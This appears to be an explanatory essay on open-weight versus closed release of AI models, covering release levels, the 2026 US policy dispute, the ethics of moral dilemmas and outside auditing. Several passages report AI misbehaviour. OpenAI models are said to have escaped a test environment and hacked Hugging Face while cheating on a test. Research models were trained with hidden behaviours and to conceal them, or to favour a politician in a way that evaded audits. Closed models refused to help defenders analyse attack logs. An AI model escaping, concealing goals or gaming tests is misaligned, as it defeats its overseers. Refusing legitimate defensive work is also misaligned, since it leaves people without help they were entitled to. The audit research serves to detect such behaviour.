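# Open or Closed Release of Powerful AI Models: Who Should Be Able to Inspect Them and Who Could Misuse Them

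## What is released when an AI model is released?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a fixed series of calculations and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what those calculations produce. During training, a computer sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a huge body of text or images, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it.

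Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer's staff some way to use or study it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), as the American company OpenAI did with GPT-4. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek v3. The choice has been contentious since 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for some months out of concern about misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a central tension between openness, which shares power that would otherwise concentrate in a few firms, and closedness, which limits harm.

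### The parts of a model

Solaiman sorts what a developer can release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them rebuild it.

People can do the most with a model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking anyone, keep sensitive data on their own machines, examine what happens inside the model as it runs, and pass copies on. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who adapt models this way to minority languages or to medical note-taking. The weights alone are not enough to reproduce the model from scratch, because they reveal little about which texts went into training or how the developer prepared them.

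Training data are mainly useful for inspection. Researchers can search them for biases or private information, although Solaiman found few tools for analysing such large datasets. Training code and settings let another team repeat the training if it has the money. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders need documentation to find out how the developer built the model and what the developer tested, though documentation alone does not let them run the model. Developers withhold these parts for reasons including privacy, competition and the worry that somebody will reuse the training code to build something harmful.

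Hosted use gives customers a service, not a part of the model. They send requests and get answers, and the developer can log requests, limit their number and close accounts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API.

Real releases mix these things. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3, a technical report on the model's design, training and evaluation, and three of the software tools used in the training, according to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. That list does not include training data, and Moonshot's own licence governs what people may do with the model.

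### Open weight and open source

Companies and newspapers often call a model like Kimi K3 "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, run, change and share a program's source code. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the software definition, published a definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the code for processing the data and for training and running the model, along with enough detail about the data for others to build something substantially similar. The developer need not publish the training data, since some models learn from sensitive material that nobody can lawfully release. Whether to require the data was the most disputed point in the drafting.

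Most downloadable models fall short of this. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but it does not publish the training code and its licence restricts their use, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source. BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built in the BigScience project, comes with data and code but also has restrictions on use. Fully open language models include GPT-J, which the research collective EleutherAI published with its training dataset, and Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025.

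The comparison with software is also misleading because programmers can read source code, whereas *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) points out that nobody can read a model's parameters. Publishing the weights therefore does not show how a model works in the way that publishing source code shows how a program works. People who have the weights can still change them by fine-tuning, without seeing the original data or code, and will usually find this easier than understanding the model.

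### From internal use to full publication

Solaiman arranged the release options on a scale from closed to open, drawing on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The closed end included models such as DeepMind's Gopher, which only the developer's own staff could study. The next option was staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners researched possible harms. The more open options were, in order, hosted access through a simple interface (the image generator Midjourney), access through an API (OpenAI's GPT-3), downloadable weights, and full publication of every component. Over those five years the large companies moved towards the closed end. Most language models with fewer than six billion parameters stayed near the open end, while most of the more powerful ones were less open.

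Staged release differs from the other items on this scale because it is a timetable, which a developer can apply to any kind of access. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their seven-level version. They split the API level in two, according to whether customers can fine-tune the model, and they distinguish publishing only the weights from publishing the weights, data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

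A developer can also gate access at several of these levels by choosing who gets in. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can shut out a user who breaks the rules. It works much less well for a download, since an approved researcher can send the file to a friend. Solaiman calls gated downloading unreliable as a technical mechanism but grants that it is still a barrier. Such barriers can fail quickly. In 2022, the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

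### What people can use in practice

A model file on a public website is available to everyone, but most people cannot use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability from accessibility. They divide accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the software and skill required) and utility (whether the model does what the person needs, for example in their language). They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at home in early 2025 required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers to house them.

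Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD tested it on eight data-centre chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, ran it on 32 H100s at $64 an hour on 28 July 2026, the day after the weights came out. No home computer can run it, but Hyperstack's setup comes to about $1,500 a day, which a university group, a small company or an organised criminal can afford for a while.

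For most people, using a hosted model is far cheaper than running one themselves. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of Moonshot's next model as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $10 per million received. At the time, nobody outside the company could download the model. A closed model with a good interface may therefore be more accessible than an open one. Solaiman and colleagues note that an easy interface also helps malicious users who have little technical skill.

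Paris and Rismani make a related criticism of the usual ways of measuring openness. They distinguish the properties of a release, the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for, and they show how one can fail to lead to the next. A licence may allow anyone to modify a model, but nobody will if fine-tuning takes more computing power than people can get. Whether they can get enough may depend on chip prices and export controls, which the developer does not set. In their hypothetical example, an organisation publishes everything about a model for a minority dialect, but the speakers never learn that they are allowed to change it.

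Expense is not a lasting safeguard, however. Engineers can reduce it by storing the weights at lower precision or by training a small model to imitate a large one, with some loss of quality. By early 2025 people could run a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on a personal computer.

### Why publication is different from waiting

A developer can open a closed model later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* records that the company offered the model through its own apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights then appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

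Nobody can make an open-weight model closed again. Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think does deter many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. These limits are a reason for care before publishing, but they don't settle whether to publish, because waiting also has disadvantages.

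Publishing a model's weights also weakens the developer's safeguards against misuse. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse by staff and software, and account bans, operate on the developer's systems and are not part of the download. The developer therefore cannot observe someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. Other safeguards are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the published weights, but people who can retrain a model can remove the refusals, and Bengio and colleagues report that this is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones.

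A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting material related to cyberattacks. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, leaving it still well over twice that of the older model.

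### Two powers

Releasing a model enables people both to inspect it and to misuse it. Access to the weights helps with both, which is why the dispute over release is hard. But the two abilities do not increase by the same amount from one kind of release to the next.

| Kind of release | Who can inspect the model | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and anyone they invite | The developer's staff |
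| Hosted use (app or API) | Users can test how it responds; only the developer sees inside | Any user who gets past the filters, monitoring and bans |
| Hosted use with fine-tuning | Users can also test how it responds to further training | Any user, with an altered model that the developer can still monitor |
| Gated download | Approved recipients can study the weights | Approved recipients and anyone they pass the file to, unmonitored |
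| Open weights | Anyone with the skill and computing power can study the weights | Anyone with the skill and computing power, unmonitored |
| Open weights, data and code | The same people, who can also study how the developer made it | The same people, who can also reuse the method to train another model |

Hosted use lets millions of people attempt misuse, under supervision, but lets almost none of them inspect the model's internals. A developer that kept its weights private but published its test results and an account of its training data would allow more inspection with little effect on misuse. Theft has the worst result because it gives the thief everything in the open-weight row without giving the public any access.

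As of early December 2026, the strongest available models are closed, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and are months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six.

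## In what sense is open or closed release a moral dilemma?

In July 2026 the choice between open and closed release became a political dispute in the United States. Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, and officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies, investors and non-profit organisations published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia and others, 2026). Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days later.

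The two sides agreed on much. The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei agreed about access and customer control and, for some uses, about competition. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

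Amodei and the signatories disagreed about two matters of fact. The signatories thought that open weights help a broad community of researchers develop safeguards, and that wide access strengthens defenders. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely in both cases. But he rejected a stronger claim than the one they made. He objected that open weights do not "necessarily" have these benefits, whereas the signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

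They also disagreed about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Amodei wanted mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warned against premature restrictions. This difference matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall an open model once its harms have been demonstrated. Neither side stated how much risk would justify keeping a model closed.

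### What the companies stood to gain

Much of the public argument was about motives. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". Anthropic does have a lot to lose from open competitors, because it sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also complains of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's model Fable, and Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with its models, as The Next Web reported on 28 July.

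The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips, so firms that run open models could become its main buyers. Replit wants cheaper models because it builds its programming service on those of other companies. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform where people share models. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft is a poor fit for this description because it sells closed models through its cloud service and also hosts open ones there, as the newsletter The State of AI pointed out. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation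 are non-profits and had no obvious commercial stake.

OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign are harder to explain by what they sell, because cheap open models could squeeze OpenAI's profits just as it prepared its own share offering, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Signing also required little of the companies, since the letter did not commit any of them to publishing anything.

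Academics have a stake too. Artzi (2026), a professor at Cornell University who also works for Google DeepMind, admits in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that his research relies on open models. He complains that self-interest on every side has hidden hard questions, such as who will pay for training if open developers build on work that closed developers paid for.

These interests are a reason to check each party's claims, but they don't make the claims false. In June, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, and Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability. Defenders of open weights make the same objection to a ban. But The Next Web also noted that Anthropic could consistently argue that selling access to a model it still controls is different from publishing one that anybody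 can copy and alter. That distinction is correct, even though it serves Anthropic's interests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban and decided against one. Every developer of a powerful model still has to choose between open and closed release. People often call this choice a dilemma, but the word can mean at least three things, which call for different responses.

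### A choice in which every option is wrong

According to McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person faces a moral dilemma when she ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. She therefore does wrong whatever she chooses. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who then goes mad. This is not a dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time. A better candidate is the mother's choice in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A concentration camp guard makes her choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

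Kant and Mill assumed that moral dilemmas could not arise under a sound moral theory. One argument for their view uses O(A) to mean "she ought to do A".

1. O(A) and O(B) are both true, but she cannot do both A and B.
2. If O(A) and O(B) are true, then O(A and B) is true. Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.
3. "Ought" implies "can": if O(A and B) is true, she can do both.
4. She cannot do both, so O(A and B) is false, which contradicts step 2.

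At least one of these claims must be rejected. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist reject step 1. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", accepted dilemmas and rejected agglomeration. Ruth Marcus argued in 1980 that rules which conflict in practice may still be consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. McConnell replies that this doesn't help someone who has to act in the actual world.

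Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think worse of her if she did not. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, she has done wrong either way. Critics answer that this argument assumes she did wrong, since regret would be just as fitting and does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong.

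Few release decisions meet the conditions for a strict dilemma, whichever side of that argument is right. A developer may have good reasons to publish its weights without having a duty to do so, and it is hard to say whom a company wrongs merely by declining to give its product away. It is more plausible that people whose lives a powerful system affects are entitled to some check on it, but a developer might be able to provide that without publishing the weights. At the extremes, one requirement plainly overrides the other. Both sides in July would have welcomed the release of a harmless translation model, and neither defended publishing a model that would let a novice start a pandemic.

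Between these extremes, one requirement may well outweigh the other without anyone being able to tell which. McConnell calls this an epistemic conflict, and even philosophers who deny that strict dilemmas exist accept that epistemic conflicts do. The right response is to look for better evidence and choose a course that one can correct if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

A developer can create this kind of conflict for itself. Suppose a company recruits researchers by promising to publish its weights and then trains a model that could help attackers kill large numbers of people. It has to break its promise or endanger strangers. This resembles Plato's weapon more than Sophie's choice, because the danger outweighs the promise, but withholding the weights still lets down the people who relied on the company's word.

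Conflicts between parties are more common. McConnell describes cases in which two agents ought to do different things but cannot both succeed. A developer may be right to withhold a model while a health ministry abroad is right to seek it to run on its own computers. One of them will fail even though neither is at fault. A moral theory that specifies what each party ought to do may therefore still leave a political problem between them.

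### Values with no common scale

A choice can also be hard because its benefits and harms are too different to measure in a single unit. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to the summary in newsroomamerica.com's *Media Monitor* (2026). Suppose publishing a model would make thousands of organisations less dependent on a few companies but would also lead to more attacks on hospitals' computers. There is no agreed way to decide how many attacks would outweigh the gain in independence.

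Philosophers use small improvements to tell such a case from an ordinary tie. If two options are exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one should settle the matter. Suppose a company's board cannot decide between publishing a model and offering it as a hosted service, and then the hosted service becomes one per cent cheaper. If the board is still undecided, the two options were never equal. The members may simply lack information, but if they would remain undecided even with all the facts, the options have no common scale on which to compare them.

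Parts of the release decision pass this test. If openness helps attackers break into some hospitals and helps defenders protect others, both effects can be counted in attacks on hospitals, and one can in principle be subtracted from the other. But the board must also weigh the result against accountability, independence or freedom of research, which can't be subtracted in the same way. It can still make a defensible choice, as legislatures do when they balance privacy against policing, but it cannot present that choice as the result of a calculation, which is one reason it matters who makes it.

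### A disagreement about facts

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) offer a less philosophical diagnosis in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. The paper appeared the year OpenAI held back GPT-2, a decision some researchers supported and others dismissed as futile or a publicity stunt. They start from the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. One principle calls for AI research to remain "open and accessible to all". Another recommends restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. Someone who endorses the whole declaration can therefore endorse both openness and restriction.

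Some people do value openness for its own sake. But Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of the disagreement comes from three kinds of belief:

- **Risks.** How likely is serious misuse, and how likely is it that secrecy will leave a few rich groups in control?
- **Efficacy.** Will holding back a model prevent misuse, or will somebody else soon publish an equivalent? Even a delay may help if defenders use the time.
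- **Future needs.** Are much more dangerous systems coming soon? If so, it is worth practising careful release on models that do not yet require it.

Events since 2019 have largely settled the third question. Few people would now cite GPT-2's capabilities to defend the caution over it, but in July 2026 both sides took for granted that attackers would use advanced AI.

One can test this diagnosis by asking whether two people would still disagree if they accepted all the same facts. Much of the July disagreement would disappear, because Amodei and the signatories all wanted secure computers, competition and useful models, and differed over what open weights do to security. But they would still need to decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits, and who has to prove their case when evidence is limited. Someone who fears a mistaken publication more than a mistaken delay will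 ask for more evidence before release, and no test result can show that they are asking for too much.

The choice between open and closed release is therefore rarely a strict dilemma. Most of the disagreement is about facts, and a smaller part, which is harder to resolve, is about which values to put first.

### The dual-use dilemma in the life sciences

Biologists have faced a similar problem. Around 2001 a group of Australian scientists tried to make a virus that would sterilise mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. They added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They published their results, even though the same change might make smallpox more deadly and resistant to the vaccine.

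In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) use this case to explain the dual-use dilemma, which arises when the same research could do good or harm. The researchers intend only good, but other people might use the results to do harm. Miller and Selgelid begin with a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and freedom of inquiry are valuable in themselves. They suggest a crude measure of danger, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. They warn against trusting this measure too far, because nobody could realistically have predicted that work on mouse contraception would point towards a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and because terrorists, scientists and security officials all adapt to one another.

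Their main advice is to look for a way around the dilemma before weighing its two sides. Scientists might publish a finding without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and give the full method only to people with security clearance. More security does not always mean less freedom, since sometimes it only costs money. They admit that such a solution is not always available.

### How releasing a model differs from publishing research

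The comparison with biology is useful but limited. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) defines the problem in terms of creating or spreading scientific knowledge. Readers of a scientific paper must supply the skill, equipment and labour to apply what they learn, whereas a current AI model can both provide knowledge and do much of the work. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, so it used an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web.

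Miller and Selgelid counted lack of know-how among the obstacles facing a would-be bioterrorist, and a model that carries out the technical steps lowers that kind of obstacle. Their dilemma depends on a malicious person taking over the research, but nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The models did so while trying to cheat on a test. Someone deciding whether to release a model must therefore consider what it might do in the hands of well-meaning users as well as criminals.

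Their compromise is also harder to apply to model weights. An editor can cut the methods section from a paper, but nobody can find the part of a model's weights that encodes how to attack a computer. The nearest equivalent is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score.

A biologist cannot supervise how readers use a method once they have learned it, but a developer can supervise the use of a hosted model for as long as it likes. Model weights are more like a sample of a virus than a paper about it, except that anyone can copy them at almost no cost and most of their uses are harmless. Freedom of inquiry is therefore a weaker argument for publishing weights than for publishing findings, but it still has some force because researchers need weights for certain kinds of study.

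### Can the dilemma be dissolved?

Many people reply that "open or closed" is a false binary. Lambert (2026), in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, places releases on a spectrum and cites Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate what a developer releases, when, and to whom. Nvidia made a similar point about the industry as a whole, writing that the world needs both open and closed models.

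The objection is right that there are more than two options, and this is a good reason to reject any argument that offers only two. But the spectrum has a sharp break, because a developer cannot take back weights once it has released them. The options in between also don't satisfy everyone. If a developer admits 50 security companies to a restricted programme, someone has to choose them, and the 51st still has no access. A developer also still has to decide what to do with the model it has just trained, even though the world contains both open and closed models.

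Amodei wrote that rigorous testing before release should determine whether open weights help attackers or defenders. Testing would narrow the dispute, and Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend studying both the risks of misuse and the harms of reduced openness. They add that a trade-off may remain even when people understand these better. Testing before release can measure what a model can do, but not what millions of people will do with it. The full evidence would arrive only after the weights were published, when the developer could no longer act on it.

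Even with perfect forecasts, people could disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose that publishing it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and that it would certainly save 100 lives through better medical software. By Miller and Selgelid's crude measure, the two sides are equal, at 100 expected deaths and 100 lives saved. Many people would still refuse the gamble, and others would call the refusal irrational, because they disagree about how to treat a small chance of catastrophe even when they agree on the numbers. Selgelid (2009) wrote in *Governance of dual-use research* that the dual-use dilemma is inherently ethical, although it has mostly been debated by experts in science and security. The same could happen with AI if people treat release decisions as a matter for testers alone.

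A third proposal is to rank the values in a fixed order. If safety always comes first, a developer may not publish anything that adds to the risk of harm, which would rule out many translation models because fraudsters can use them. If openness always comes first, the developer must publish even a model that would let a novice start a pandemic. Hardly anyone accepts either result. McConnell, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, illustrates the general point with promises. Preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a small promise, but keeping an important promise can outweigh preventing a slight harm.

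Ranking values also fails when the same value supports both sides. The break-in at Hugging Face gave people concerned with security a reason to fear capable models in the wrong hands and a reason to want models that defenders can run themselves, so putting security first doesn't settle the question. A more modest rule can still be defended, that avoiding mass deaths takes priority once the danger passes some threshold. But to apply it, a developer still has to make a choice about values to decide where the threshold lies, and resolve a dispute about facts to judge whether the model has crossed it.

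### What a developer owes to those who lose

Even a correct decision leaves some people worse off, and the developer may owe them something. In Ross's example, a person who breaks a minor promise to help someone in distress has done nothing wrong, but he should still make it up to the person he let down. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that has been defeated. This regret is fairly simple to explain in release decisions, because a researcher who wanted to check a model for faults still has that interest after the developer decides to withhold it, and so do the people whom the faults would affect.

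A developer that keeps its weights private therefore owes the people it shuts out an explanation specific enough for them to dispute. Where possible, it also owes them another way to inspect the model and a date when it will reconsider. A developer that publishes its weights has an obligation to the people whom misuse might harm. It cannot know in advance who they are, so it has to act before release, for example by warning the operators of vulnerable systems and giving them time to prepare.

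The philosopher Lisa Tessman, whom McConnell cites, distinguishes losses that some other good can make up for from losses that no benefit can. A laboratory that has to wait six months for access can recover most of what it lost, but nobody can compensate a person killed in an attack. When lives are at stake and the evidence is unclear, this difference favours waiting. The argument weakens if the developer never gives the laboratory access, because the laboratory's loss then grows every month.

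## What can outsiders check, and with what access?

A powerful AI model can affect people who never use it. An employer may use one to sort job applications, and an attacker may use one to break into a hospital's computers. The job applicants and patients did not choose this risk, and they have little reason to trust the developer's claim that its model is fair and safe, because the developer makes money when people believe it. They therefore have a claim to reasons for thinking the model is safe, and to evidence tested by someone other than the developer.

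Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that people in the EU who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may in turn entitle them to a remedy. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't ensure an accurate explanation, because its account often doesn't match the process that produced the decision.

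Few people want to inspect a model themselves. Most are content to rely on an inspector, as they do for bridges. But an inspector's findings are more trustworthy than the developer's own only if the inspector can examine the parts of the model that might fail, criticize the developer without being penalized, and publish the results. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore meet the demand for outside inspection only by giving suitable people enough access and independence.

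### Levels of access

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this "black-box" access was not enough. They distinguished it from partial ("grey-box") access, white-box access, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, documents and other information about how the developer built and tested the model.

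| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input she chooses | Whether the model does something on the inputs she tries |
| Partial | Also some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is, without waiting for it to appear |
| White-box | Also the weights, all internal activity and unrestricted fine-tuning | Whether the model has abilities that it does not normally display, and what drives its decisions |
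| Data, documents and staff | Training data, code, internal test results and answers from engineers | What went into the model, what the developer knew and how it responded |

Black-box testing can find faults but cannot prove that a model has none. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no fault. By a standard rule of thumb, she can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations. Her test would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations about three-quarters of the time, yet that fault would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

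White-box access lets an auditor calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to guide the search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for a slant, while one with white-box access can check whether the activations differ between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from the activations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many harmless replies.

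*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) presents a way to test a model for bias by changing its internal activations and measuring how its predictions shift. This method often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests had shown little, and a different kind of black-box test confirmed the bias. Without such an audit, a rejected job applicant might have no way of learning that the model had treated her unfairly.

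Outsiders cannot answer some questions from the model alone. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor with the weights but not the data could not have reliably found them. Internal test results can show whether the developer knew of a fault and released the model anyway.

There is also a case for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an informative audit needs because, unlike documents, it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Google went further in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but later experiments give it more support than one might expect.

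### Experiments with hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses at what was wrong. With only an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals helped somewhat on the easier models and little or not at all on the harder ones.

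This result counts against assuming that deeper access automatically produces a better audit, but it doesn't show that white-box access is useless. An auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test, so she has at least as much information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes ignored a helpful tool, or saw the relevant evidence and drew no conclusion from it, so a better auditor might do better with the same tools. Most of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells closed models. However, the researchers released their models and code, so anyone who doubts the result can check it.

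The agent also had an advantage over real auditors because it knew that every model had something to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much such knowledge matters. They trained small models to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only in conversations with certain users. Standard black-box tests detected this in 0% of attempts unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no test succeeded more than 17% of the time.

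Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how worrying samples of the data were. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from the harmful part. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating did. These counts are tiny, and a careful attacker might be able to disguise the data. Still, one suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation, and screening doesn't require guessing the politician's name first.

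### How much access auditors get

Auditors of closed models get more access than they did in 2024, but it is still far from complete. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published record up to January 2026. Some companies had let evaluators test versions of a model without its usual refusals, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or fine-tune it. The review found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, or of a leading company giving them more than an outline of the training data.

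Outside evaluators also often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in that time evaluators can find obvious faults but can seldom design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

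Later in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test models they used internally. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (Backlist), METR could read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies kept the right to approve which of that evidence METR used publicly.

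### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its new model has no hidden behaviour and no dangerous biological knowledge. A user, a contracted evaluator and someone who holds the weights each try to check both claims.

The user can disprove either statement with a single clear example. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users of DeepSeek's chatbot discovered, simply by asking, that it would not discuss Tiananmen Square. But those users knew what to ask about. If the user asks about dangerous viruses and the model refuses to answer, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or had its reply blocked by a separate filter. She can report that she found nothing, which is weak evidence for both statements.

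The contracted evaluator can tell whether the model doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it if the developer turns off the filters and provides a version that doesn't refuse. He can then measure how well the model does on biological tasks compared with experts or older models. If he may also fine-tune it, he can check for knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal. This gives him a reasonable estimate of the model's biological knowledge, at least for the tasks he had time to try. He is less able to rule out hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed with similar access because they did not know whom to suspect. His best chance would be to screen the training data, which developers rarely allow.

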